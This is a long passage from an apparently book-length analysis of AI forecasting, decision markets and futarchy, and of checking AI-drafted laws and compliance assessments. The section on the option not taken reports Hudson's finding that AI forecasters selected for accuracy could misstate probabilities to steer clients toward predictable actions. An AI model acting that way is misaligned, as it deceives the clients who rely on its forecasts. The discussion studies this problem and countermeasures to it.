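The superforecasters and the experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than actually occurred.

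The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a factor of 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI questions gives a factor of about 65, but this assumes the questions are independent. All four depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so the true factor could be much closer to that of a single question.

More recent forecasts have made the same kind of mistake. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It lists a forecast from summer 2026, when top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. One such miss would mean little by itself, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but it is more worrying as part of a pattern.

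The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions with their views about catastrophes by 2100. It found correlations close to zero, so short-range accuracy did not show whose estimates of long-term risk to believe. Short-range skill may still help with long-range questions. With only 38 resolved questions, luck had a large effect on each person's accuracy score, which would hide a modest relationship. Accurate forecasters could also be better at judging long-term risks without consistently giving higher or lower estimates than others.

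A good record on short-range forecasts is a reason to trust a system to find evidence, estimate base rates and avoid careless overconfidence. It is a much weaker reason to accept the system's probability of a catastrophe in 2060, or of a technology with no close precedent. The record also counts for less when a forecast is conditional on a decision, such as a government adopting a policy. Even an excellent record on elections and share prices would not show whether the system shares other forecasters' bias about AI.

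Clients can get some evidence sooner by asking what a long-range forecast implies for the next few years. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Such questions help only if forecasters who disagree about the long run also disagree about the near term. If two forecasters disagree about 2060 but expect the same events until 2050, clients can't tell from their scores which one to believe until it is too late to act on the answer.

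## Turning a strategic question into conditional forecasts and decision markets

An adviser can turn part of a strategic question into conditional forecasts, each of which gives the probability of an outcome if someone takes a particular action. For example, no event will settle whether a government should require AI companies to report serious incidents, but the adviser can forecast the risk of a disaster if the government adopts the rule and the risk if it does not.

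A single forecast of the risk would not work, because the government's response could make it wrong. Suppose the risk is 25% without the rule and 12.5% with it, and the government will adopt the rule if the forecast is above 20%. Any forecast above 20% then lowers the risk to 12.5%, and any other forecast leaves it at 25%, so no single forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a separate forecast for each option solves this problem, as long as the forecasts affect the outcome only through the decision. If a high forecast also made companies more careful, even the separate forecasts might have no correct answer.

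### Writing the questions

The adviser first has to specify the options. A reporting rule could cover ten companies or a thousand, give them a day or a month to report, and keep the reports secret or publish them. If the option is just "a reporting rule", forecasters will average over the versions they expect, and the resulting forecast may not fit any of them. A workable list might be a mandatory rule for developers of the largest models with reports due in 15 days, a voluntary scheme, and waiting a year before deciding. Forecasts can help rank these three, but they can't show whether an unlisted option would have been better.

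The next step is to choose outcomes and dates. One option is to forecast whether an AI system causes an incident with at least ten deaths or $500 million in damage by the end of 2030. This is a better outcome than the number of reported incidents, which a reporting rule raises by design. But it leaves out near misses, public trust, legal costs for small companies and anything the rule prevents after 2030. Some of these could have separate forecasts, but others have no good measure, such as whether citizens feel they have a say in how companies use AI.

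Forecasts also can't determine how much safety is worth. Two ministers could agree on every forecast, including that a rule costing $100 million would cut the probability of a serious incident by 12.5 percentage points, and still disagree about whether to adopt it. A minister who puts the harm from an incident at $1 billion would value the reduction at $125 million and accept the rule, while one who puts the harm at $700 million would value it at $87.5 million and reject the rule.

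The adviser then writes resolution rules, which define exactly what counts as a yes. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of the play-money forecasting site Manifold, gives an example of a bad rule. A question about war with Venezuela could count an attack on any ship that had left the country, but by that definition the war had already begun. For the reporting rule, someone has to decide whether AI caused an incident and what happens to the forecasts if parliament passes a weaker version or repeals the rule after a year.

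The test for an incident also has to be equally sensitive under every option. Investigators may recognise AI's role in every serious incident if companies must file reports, but in only half of them otherwise. A reporting rule that halves the risk from 25% to 12.5% would then appear to have no effect, because both questions would resolve yes 12.5% of the time.

Serious incidents are rare, so the adviser might add early indicators, such as whether, by the middle of 2028, five companies have fixed a fault that another company reported. These give some feedback while there is still time to change the strategy. But they measure information sharing, not safety, and predicting one from the other is itself a forecast that few events will test. Companies that know about the indicator can also raise it by reporting and fixing trivial faults.

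Finally, forecasters give a probability for each outcome under each option, all on the same day and with the same information. Three options and four outcomes require 12 forecasts, which would cost only about $100 at $8 each, the price of the AI forecast of colds described earlier. But the probabilities leave out the reasoning behind them, and some strategic advice can't be converted into forecasts.

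### Why accurate conditional forecasts can mislead

Governments often act because they have seen signs of trouble, which can make a good policy look bad. In the following invented case, a warning sign appears half the time, and the rule always halves the risk of a serious incident.

| | Warning sign | No warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts the rule | 80% | 20% |
| Risk without the rule | 40% | 10% |
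| Risk with the rule | 20% | 5% |

Averaged over both situations, the rule cuts the risk from 25% to 12.5%. But 80% of adoptions follow a warning sign, so the risk given adoption is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. Only 20% of refusals follow a warning sign, so the risk given refusal is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. A minister who reads these two forecasts as the effects of adopting and refusing the rule will conclude that it slightly raises the risk.

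Scoring the forecasts would not reveal the problem, because both are accurate. If the same situation arose a thousand times, incidents would follow about 17% of adoptions and 16% of refusals, so the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated.

The more reliably the government responds to warnings, the worse the rule looks in the forecasts. If the government always adopts the rule after a warning sign and never otherwise, the forecast risk is 20% with the rule and 10% without it. If it adopts the rule 70% of the time after a sign and 30% of the time otherwise, the forecasts are 15.5% and 19%. The forecast risk is then correctly lower with the rule, but only by 3.5 percentage points, when the rule actually cuts the risk by 12.5.

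Statisticians call this confounding. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, describes a hypothetical market on whether the United States would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. In the example, whether Kim Jong-un still led North Korea affected both the election and the risk of an attack, so the market price did not show how electing Clinton would change that risk.

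One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts with and without the warning sign. With the sign, the forecasters would put the risk at 20% if the rule is adopted and 40% if it isn't. Without the sign, they would put it at 5% and 10%. The rule's benefit would then be obvious. This works only if the forecasters know which signs the government responds to. They can't allow for a confidential briefing that only the minister has seen.

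A client can also ask an AI system directly what the risk would be if a lottery imposed the rule. The right answer is 12.5%, and a good forecaster might well give it. But nobody can score that answer unless the government holds a lottery. The client therefore has to choose between a question they can score against events and the question that matters for the decision.

### The option not taken

Even without confounding, we can check only the forecast for the option the government chooses. If it adopts the rule, nobody will learn how accurate the forecast without the rule was, and a forecaster can exploit this.

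The problem is easiest to see in a decision market. This is a set of markets, one for each available action, where traders bet on what will happen if that action is taken. Someone then uses these conditional forecasts to choose an action. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999 and recalls the idea's history in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Traders usually get their money back if the decision-maker doesn't take the action their bet was about.

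Suppose the market forecasts a 20% risk with the rule and 25% without it, and pays traders $1 million times their improvement to the Brier score. One trader knows that the risk is really 20% with the rule and 35% without it. If the trader corrects only the second forecast, the government adopts the rule, cancels the market on refusal and pays nothing. If the trader also raises the forecast with the rule to 40%, the government rejects the rule and cancels the market on adoption, so the false forecast is never scored. The trader then earns an expected $10,000 for the correction to 35%, but the country faces a risk of 35% instead of 20%.

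This example is adapted from one about hiring in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues. As they explain, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts in a decision market if the decision-maker simply picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any method of choosing that gives some option no chance of being picked.

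A lone adviser can have a different reason to lie. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. An honest adviser leads the client to the first action and expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the adviser claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the client takes the second, and the adviser expects a better, lower score of 0.1875 because that action's outcome is easier to predict. Hudson warns that AI systems could learn to steer clients toward predictable actions if developers select them for accuracy.

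Some scoring rules give a single adviser an incentive to recommend the best action honestly, but they have to score good and bad outcomes differently. So the client has to rank the outcomes in advance, which may be the hardest part of the strategic question.

### Choosing at random and what it costs

Chen and colleagues restore the incentive to forecast honestly by having the decision-maker choose at random, with known probabilities, and dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen. The best-looking option can have most of the probability, but every option needs some chance of being chosen.

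Suppose the government takes the better-looking option with 95% probability and the other with 5%. The trader who honestly corrects the forecast for the case without the rule now has a 5% chance of a payment 20 times as large, so the correction is still worth $10,000 on average. Falsely forecasting 40% for the case with the rule now loses $40,000 on average, because it moves that forecast 20 points away from the truth. Doing both therefore loses $30,000 on average.

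Weighting by the inverse of the probability also removes the confounding in the earlier example. An adoption after a warning sign would count 1.25 times (1/0.8), and one without a sign would count five times (1/0.2). The weighted risk with the rule is then 12.5%, which is the correct figure. But the 80% and 20% have to be the odds of a real lottery. If they only describe how often ministers act, something else ministers know could still bias the result.

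The lottery sometimes makes the government take the worse option. Smaller odds reduce the expected loss from this but increase the largest possible payment to forecasters. In the table, an incident costs $1 billion and the better option cuts its probability by 12.5 percentage points. The forecasts start at 50%, so traders can improve the Brier score by at most 0.25, worth $250,000 before weighting.

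| Chance of taking the worse option | Expected loss from taking it | Largest possible payment to forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 5% | $6.25 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $1.25 million | $25 million |
| 0.1% | $125,000 | $250 million |

The average payment does not rise, because the largest payments become rarer. But the government must be able to cover the worst case, so with a budget of $5 million, it has to give the worse option at least a 5% chance of being chosen.

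Traders face large risks too, since someone who makes a forecast worse could owe 20 times the usual amount. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) limits this risk by having traders pay for contracts in advance. With a 5% chance of refusal, a contract would pay $20 if the government refused the rule and an incident followed. If the chance of an incident after a refusal were 25%, the contract would be worth 25 cents. The buyer would lose the 25 cents in the 95% of cases where the government adopted the rule, however good the buyer's judgment was. The theory assumes that traders care only about average winnings, but many experts would probably stay away.

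The hardest part may be keeping the promise to randomize. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who has just learned which candidate is better is unlikely to hire the other one because of a lottery. A government would find it even harder to tell the public that it had rejected a rule expected to prevent disasters because of a random draw.

A lottery is easier to defend if it determines only the order in which a policy takes effect. A government could draw lots to decide which half of the eligible companies start reporting a year early. Individual companies rarely cause disasters, so the forecasts would have to be about something more common, such as how quickly companies fix faults. The other companies might also learn from the first group's reports, which would hide some of the benefit.

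### Futarchy and its critics

Futarchy is Hanson's name for government by decision markets. Voters and their representatives would define a measure of national welfare, traders would bet on how each proposed policy would affect it, and the government would adopt the policies that market prices indicated would raise it.

The blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that decision markets have a fundamental flaw, because conditional prices need not reflect what a decision would cause. One of Dynomight's examples has a market for each of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Everyone learns which kind coin B is a day before trading ends. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

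Coin A is the better bet given what people know at the start, but contracts on coin B are worth more. If B turns out to be the heads coin, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the buyer gets $1. If B is the tails coin, its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, set up this market. Traders behaved as Dynomight had predicted and soon pushed coin B to about 90%, the Manifold newsletter reports.

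Hanson accepts the result but calls the flaw minor. The bias appears when new information arrives after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. Hanson would therefore hold the market just before the decision and let people with inside information trade. If the decision date is uncertain, a new market could open before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

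This would work in the reporting example if traders knew about the warning sign before the prices settled. They would then compare 20% with 40%, or 5% with 10%. But governments seldom decide so neatly. Ministers keep receiving briefings until they sign, and a bill may change several times in parliament.

Another of Hanson's posts, *Decision Selection Bias*, considers a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive and finds that the bias reverses the right decision only in unusual cases. The reporting example partly supports this, since the forecasts rank the options wrongly only when the government follows the warning sign more than about 78% of the time. But the forecasts understate the benefit even when the government follows the sign much less often, which matters if it compares the benefit with the cost.

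The same post suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the government would otherwise adopt. This is less harmful than randomly adopting bad ones, but in the reporting example it barely changes the forecasts, which become 17.0% with the rule and 16.9% without. A commenter asked whether the market would need to count only the random rejections, and in this example it would. When the government wants the rule but it is randomly rejected, the risk is 34%, twice the 17% with the rule.

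Such a market would give traders little incentive because it would pay out in only one case in 40. A trader who thinks a 25-cent contract is worth 35 cents would expect to gain a quarter of a cent, the same as three months' interest on 25 cents in a savings account paying 4% a year. The Manifold newsletter raises the same objection to conditional markets in general.

Some critics doubt that letting the market decide would remove the bias. Traders might come to believe that prices favour a reporting rule only when other traders have evidence of danger. They would then treat adoption as evidence that the underlying risk is high, even with no minister involved, and the rule would look worse than it is. But traders whose own purchase would tip the decision can't treat it as evidence of what others know. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many traders have information of their own.

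Letting insiders trade creates another difficulty, because the people who know most about AI incidents work for the companies that the rule would burden. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster who gets a kickback if the mayor moves a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall, and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier's solution is a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the decision. If the rule would cost a company $50 million, the payments would have to offset $50 million, whereas an honest correction in the earlier example earned only $10,000. The government would also need to know how much the rule would cost the company.

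Refunds make manipulation cheap when it succeeds. A company could bid up the forecast of incidents under the rule, and if the government then rejected the rule, the company would get its money back. Other traders could profit from correcting the price only if they moved it far enough for the government to adopt the rule.

### Markets in practice

Prediction markets have grown quickly, but much of the trading has nothing to do with policy. Astral Codex Ten's January 2026 *Mantic Monday* reported that monthly trading had risen from millions of dollars to billions. Sports made up 81% of the volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket. One Polymarket market, on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week, had reached $686,000.

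Manifold users also used a decision market to play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent called Tumbles. Each round, Tumbles chose a move in secret, and the traders played whichever move had the highest price. The traders won 4–3, which is weak evidence for futarchy because random play would also win half of such matches. Hanson thinks theory can only partly settle how people will behave in decision markets, and he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

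The experiments with AI forecasters by Hudson and by Wang and Pfeiffer test two ways of getting honest forecasts without a lottery. The experiments are simulations, so they don't show how AI traders would behave in a real market.

### Getting honest forecasts without a lottery

Hudson has two or more AI systems forecast the result of every option and scores each system by how much its accuracy exceeds the others' average. A system no longer gains by steering the client towards a predictable option, because that improves its rivals' accuracy just as much. Hudson proves that the client can then simply choose the option with the best forecast. In a toy environment, training with this score made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

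The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Two AI systems that learned from similar data may share a mistake about a reporting rule, and competition gives neither a way to discover it. The method also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be accurate about options the client doesn't take.

A second approach is to score forecasts against something the decision-maker can observe regardless of which option they choose. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) call this a proxy in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. Before deciding on the rule, the government could run a confidential six-month trial at a few companies and ask forecasters how many unreported faults the trial had found. The government could score every answer immediately and then choose whichever option looked best.

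In the simulations, the decision-maker and several learning agents each received a clue about one of two actions, and each clue was right two-thirds of the time. The agents learned to forecast the decision-maker's clue, and the resulting decisions were about as good as those of a statistical model that had all the clues. A real trial would be harder to interpret, because forecasters could predict its results perfectly and still not know whether finding more faults prevents disasters. They must also be unable to see or influence the results, and the government must report them honestly.

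If the government has no proxy of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest paying one expert a share of the benefit from the decision and using that expert's information as the proxy. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers a simpler arrangement, in which a single expert recommends an action and is paid in a way that aligns their interests with the decision-maker's. In both arrangements, the government must put a value on each outcome before it can calculate the payment, so the two ministers who disagreed about the harm from an incident would first have to agree on a figure.

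## Checking AI-drafted laws, regulations and compliance analyses

Officials have begun to use AI to turn policies their governments have chosen into legal text. Some parts of a draft are much easier to check than others. A clerk can confirm in minutes that a cited report exists, but nobody can confirm before a rule takes effect that it will reduce accidents. The table divides the checking into five layers and gives a procedure and a stopping rule for each.

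| Layer | Procedure | When to stop | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Citations | Look up every source, and read the passage behind each claim that supports a provision | When someone has looked up all of them; return the draft if any is invented | Whether the policy follows from the sources |
| 2. Cross-references and definitions | Have software list every defined term, cross-reference and date, and resolve whatever it flags | When a run on the final text flags nothing | Whether the definitions are the right ones |
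| 3. Fit with existing law | Search twice, by different methods, for conflicting laws and cases, and have a lawyer read each one | When a fresh search finds nothing that would change the text | Conflicts that every search missed |
| 4. Decisions in particular cases | Write down cases and the intended answers before reading the draft, apply the draft to them, then search for disputed cases | When all the cases come out as intended and the only remaining disputes are ones the drafters choose to leave to the courts | Cases that nobody thought of |
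| 5. Effects | Use forecasts, trials and evidence from similar rules | When more analysis would not change the decision; then set a date to review the rule | Whether the rule works |

It makes sense to do the checks in the order listed, because the first two take little work and a failure in either can make the rest unnecessary.

### Invented references

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which was published for public comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrawn 16 days later. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) reports that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without properly checking them (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

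One person spending two minutes on each reference could have looked up all 67 in under two and a half hours. A spot check would have been much less reliable. Six of the references were fake, and a random sample of ten would miss all six about 36% of the time.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, made a similar mistake in two reports in late 2025. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious when links in the reports did not work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. Links can break because websites change, but one address, supposedly for a Microsoft page about a Russian hacker group, contained the name APT29, whereas Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard.

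ENISA blamed human error and said it had used AI only for minor editorial revisions. If so, even light AI editing can introduce false references, so reviewers have to check references after the last edit.

Correct references would not have been enough to make South Africa's draft AI policy a good one, because they would not have resolved questions about what it proposed. The draft included an insurance "superfund" to compensate people harmed by AI when it was unclear who was liable. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) raises questions about who would pay for the fund, how compensation would be calculated and how well companies would have to explain their AI systems' decisions.

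False references do not prove that a policy is bad, either. The South African department at first maintained that the errors did not affect the substance of the draft, African Insider reported. ENISA seems to have taken a similar view of its October report, since the revision log in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) lists only edits to references. Both could be right. But nobody can have read an invented source, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone checked the parts that are harder to check.

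### Consistency within the draft and with other laws

Small errors in a legal text can have large effects. In 2015, a typo in the 900-page Affordable Care Act nearly brought down the US health care reforms, before the Supreme Court excused it. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* cites this as an example of the mistakes human drafters make.

Software can find many such errors. Suppose the incident-reporting rule discussed earlier defines "serious incident" in section 2, but section 7 requires companies to report every "major incident". A program can flag "major incident" as undefined, and a person can then decide whether the drafter meant something different by it. A draft has a finite number of terms and cross-references, so reviewers can finish this check.

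Checking a draft against existing law is open-ended. A lawyer can readily tell whether a rule agrees with the holding of one court case, but verifying that it agrees with all relevant precedent is much harder. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) uses this contrast to argue that agencies should not use AI output if checking it takes about as much effort as doing the analysis themselves.

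As in the earlier comparison of human and AI memos, this is too strict if a person's work would need the same review.

An agency can also ask AI for a list of the laws and cases most likely to conflict with the draft, with the relevant passages. Such a list is easier to check than a verdict because a lawyer can check each item separately, and any real conflict it identifies is useful even if the list is incomplete. When two searches find few of the same conflicts, this suggests that many remain unfound, as with software flaws.

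### Translating a rule into logic

A rule can fit existing law and still produce results that nobody intended. One way to find such results is to translate the rule into logic, as true-or-false conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". A program called a solver can then search for a combination of facts on which two rules contradict each other, or on which two translations of the same rule give different answers.

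For example, Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans certain systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer a person's race. An exception allows the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". It is unclear whether the police must also have acquired their data lawfully.

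Let *L* mean that the system labels or filters data, *P* that it categorises data for the police, and *A* that the data were lawfully acquired. The two readings are:

- **Broad:** the exception applies if (*L* and *A*) or *P*.
- **Narrow:** the exception applies if (*L* or *P*) and *A*.

Three conditions allow eight combinations of facts. The readings agree on six of them and differ on the two in which *P* is true and *A* is false. An example is a police force that sorts people by race using photographs it obtained illegally. Article 5 bans this system on the narrow reading but not on the broad one, although other laws might still ban it. A drafter who sees this case can choose a reading and rewrite the sentence to make that choice clear.

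An experiment in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) revealed the ambiguity. Nine AI models each translated ten EU provisions into logic, and a solver compared the 90 translations in pairs. On a case about this exception, four models classified the system as prohibited and four as not prohibited. Lawyers also disagree about the clause. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading.

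Of the 360 pairs of translations, 304 had enough in common for a useful comparison, and about half of these disagreed on at least one case. Translations with very similar structures often disagreed, so a reviewer can't rely on structural similarity to judge whether two translations are equivalent.

Vernie and Grabmair reduced the disagreements to 148 representative cases, about 15 per provision, and had an AI model describe them in ordinary language. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes for each case, checking a provision's cases takes less than four hours, which is little time for an important law.

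But the descriptions also need checking. In the Article 5 description, a company sells a system to police forces, and the system is not for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets. The description omits whether the police acquired their own data lawfully, which is the fact that separates the two readings above. Vernie and Grabmair did not separately test how well the descriptions matched the logic.

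Some disagreements come from a plain mistake by one model. Under EU consumer law, a contract term can count as unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. Kimi K2.5 treated a term as not negotiated only if the supplier had drafted it in advance and also could not prove it was negotiated. Two other models correctly accepted either condition. In the test case, a gym manager improvised a clause limiting the gym's liability for injuries to €500, and Kimi's version wrongly let it stand.

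Comparing translations can't reveal an error that all of them share. Kimi and one of the two models that got the gym case right also made the same mistake about another part of the provision, so comparing those two would not reveal it. All nine models had only the provision, without the official guidelines or court decisions that a lawyer would consult.

### A contradiction in the US tax code

The same method can find contradictions within a statute. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts profit from selling a home, up to $250,000 for one person or $500,000 for a couple, if they have owned and lived in it for at least two years. People who have to move sooner, for example because of a new job, get a reduced exemption. The reduction applies to the individual or joint limit, "whichever is applicable", but the statute does not specify which applies if only one spouse meets the two-year requirement.

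Suppose one spouse has lived in the house for the required 24 months and the other for only 12. The couple's exemption is $375,000 if each spouse's share is calculated separately ($250,000 + 12/24 × $250,000), but $250,000 if the joint limit is reduced instead (12/24 × $500,000). Lawsky (2026), in *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, used an automated theorem prover to help establish this contradiction.

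Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, tested whether AI could find a contradiction in a section of a statute. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded with only one of three prompts, and that prompt quoted the phrase "whichever is applicable". They also had GPT-4o translate the section into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The translation had four serious errors. For example, it contained only one of the section's two readings, so it could not have been used to detect the contradiction.

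The researchers ran the corrected program with different lengths of time since one spouse had last used the exemption. The readings gave different results from one month to 23 months and the same results from 24 months on. The program also matched Lawsky's results, but this is not independent confirmation, because the researchers had used Lawsky's model to find the four errors. Finding one known contradiction is also weak evidence that the method can find unknown ones.

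A US Treasury regulation already settles the matter by requiring couples to add their separate amounts. A program that reads only the statute would therefore report a problem that other law has solved, so a lawyer has to review its findings. Lawsky argues that lawmakers, courts and agencies, not programmers, should resolve such contradictions. Catala, a programming language for law, requires programmers to state which rule takes priority, which helps keep some contradictions out of the code. TaxProf Blog (2026) recommends using Catala while drafting a law, but notes that this is easier for a new law than for small amendments to an old one.

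### Translations that run but encode the wrong rule

Code that mistranslates a rule may run without any warning. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked GPT-4 to translate four short rules into code. Three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule, and Wiles noticed the errors only much later, while preparing the paper.

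One rule required people to leave the room if they were blond or not wearing a tie, so only people who wore a tie and were not blond could stay. GPT-4's code told everyone to leave. When Wiles ran it on all four combinations of tie and hair colour, it gave the right answer for three of them, and the wrong answer was in the first line of the test results.

Another rule required satellites to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so it would calculate a distance of zero for a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station.

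Wiles used a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and newer models would probably avoid these particular errors. But the much newer models that Vernie and Grabmair tested still often disagreed. Tests should include cases in which the rule does not apply. For each condition, a reviewer can write a case in which only that condition fails, and decide the correct answer before running the code.

Test cases are less useful if the drafter has hidden a loophole. Schneier on Security warns that AI could help lobbyists and other powerful groups produce "microlegislation", loopholes that may go unnoticed until they take effect. A reviewer could remove each exception from the draft in turn, use a solver to find the cases whose outcome changes, and ask who benefits from the exception in those cases. This would expose many narrow exceptions, as long as the draft is translated into logic correctly.

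### The plan to draft US transport rules with Gemini

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough." He said that Gemini should produce a draft within 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for outside review in 30 days.

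At a demonstration for more than 100 staff the month before, the presenter had claimed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. One employee took this to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product". Gemini's sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

Proofreading can catch a false citation or a wrong section number, but it will rarely reveal a conflict with another law or a case where the rule gives a bad result. Finding those problems takes experienced lawyers and engineers. Since President Trump returned to office, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

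There is still a good case for using AI to draft rules. Complex regulations can take years to write, and people can die while a useful safety rule is delayed. Human drafters also make serious mistakes. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written. The councillor who proposed it did not disclose this before the vote. Ohio used AI to revise its regulations, and its then lieutenant governor claimed that this removed 2.2 million unnecessary words. Ascher suggests other uses, such as arguing against a proposal or summarising public comments. An agency could test the summaries by comparing them with its staff's analyses of comments on past rules.

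Faster drafting may save less time than its supporters expect. Schneier on Security argues that drafting rarely holds up a new law, because negotiating and agreeing on its content takes much longer. The greater benefit may be that experts have more time for checking. Suppose a lawyer spends 100 hours drafting each rule and 60 hours checking it. If AI does the drafting, the lawyer can use those 160 hours to check two rules for 80 hours each. If the agency demands four rules instead, each gets only 40 hours. Zerzan's remark that the department was "flooding the zone" suggests that it wanted more rules. Ascher argues that an agency should use no more AI text than it can review.

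The department's later AI policy, dated 26 August 2026, is more careful and requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final action document (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). This improves on proofreading, but the policy does not define what the reviewer must check or how much time the review should get. It also may not cover proposed rules, which are not final actions.

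Under the policy, AI prompts and outputs are deleted after seven days unless staff save them as official records. Ascher recommends that reviewers see the prompts, because a leading question can produce a one-sided answer. Even on Zerzan's 30-day schedule, the prompts for a rule could be deleted before the review begins.

The policy itself would fail a second-layer check. It gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026" and places the Freedom of Information Act in title 49 of the US Code instead of title 5. There is no sign that AI caused these errors, and a careful reader could have fixed both in minutes.

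### Whether an organisation complies in fact

Companies may also ask AI whether they comply with a regulation. AI can compare texts to judge whether a company's documents describe what the regulation requires. Compliance also depends on whether the company does what those documents describe.

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested the comparison of technical documents with the law. They had an AI model write 120 excerpts from the technical documents of fictional high-risk systems, with about two-thirds of the excerpts designed to breach an article of the EU AI Act. Three people from a team of six with legal training then rated how likely each excerpt was to comply, on a scale from 1 to 5.

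The experts' agreement was moderate, at 0.651 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One excerpt about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Part of the disagreement came from two experts, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient. Without them, agreement rises to 0.786.

Ten AI models rated the same excerpts. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.863 for agreement with the experts' median rating and came within one point of it on all but seven excerpts. This does not show that it is better than the experts, because a median smooths out individual errors and the two figures use different measures, but it is a strong result for a 2025 model. By some estimates, a compliance assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500 per system, so using AI for this part of the work could save a lot of money.

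Some models rated the excerpts too highly. OpenAI's o3-mini rated 54.2% of them above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced a similar upward bias but made its ratings less accurate overall. A client who wants to use such a model should first test it on documents with known breaches.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tools that companies can already use. Most are questionnaires, and only two use AI. The researchers completed eight questionnaires for each of six fictional systems and analysed the 48 resulting reports. The tools usually covered the system's risk category, but were less consistent about duties such as data governance and cybersecurity. Many reports used vague or conditional language, or repeated the legal duty without explaining who should do what. Tao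 and colleagues warn that relying on these tools may create a "false sense of compliance".

Better tools of this kind would still depend on the information the company provides. Suppose a bank's documents state that an employee reviews every loan application that its AI system rejects. The documents may meet the AI Act's requirement for human oversight even if the employee confirms each rejection after two seconds. To find out how carefully the employee reviews the applications, an auditor has to examine the logs, watch the employee at work or submit test applications.

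The auditor can stop after checking 60 randomly chosen rejections if all of them show a real review. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for software tests, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all rejections lack one. AI could read every log instead of 60, but someone independent of the bank would still have to confirm that the logs are complete and genuine.

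## How persuasive advice passes for correct advice

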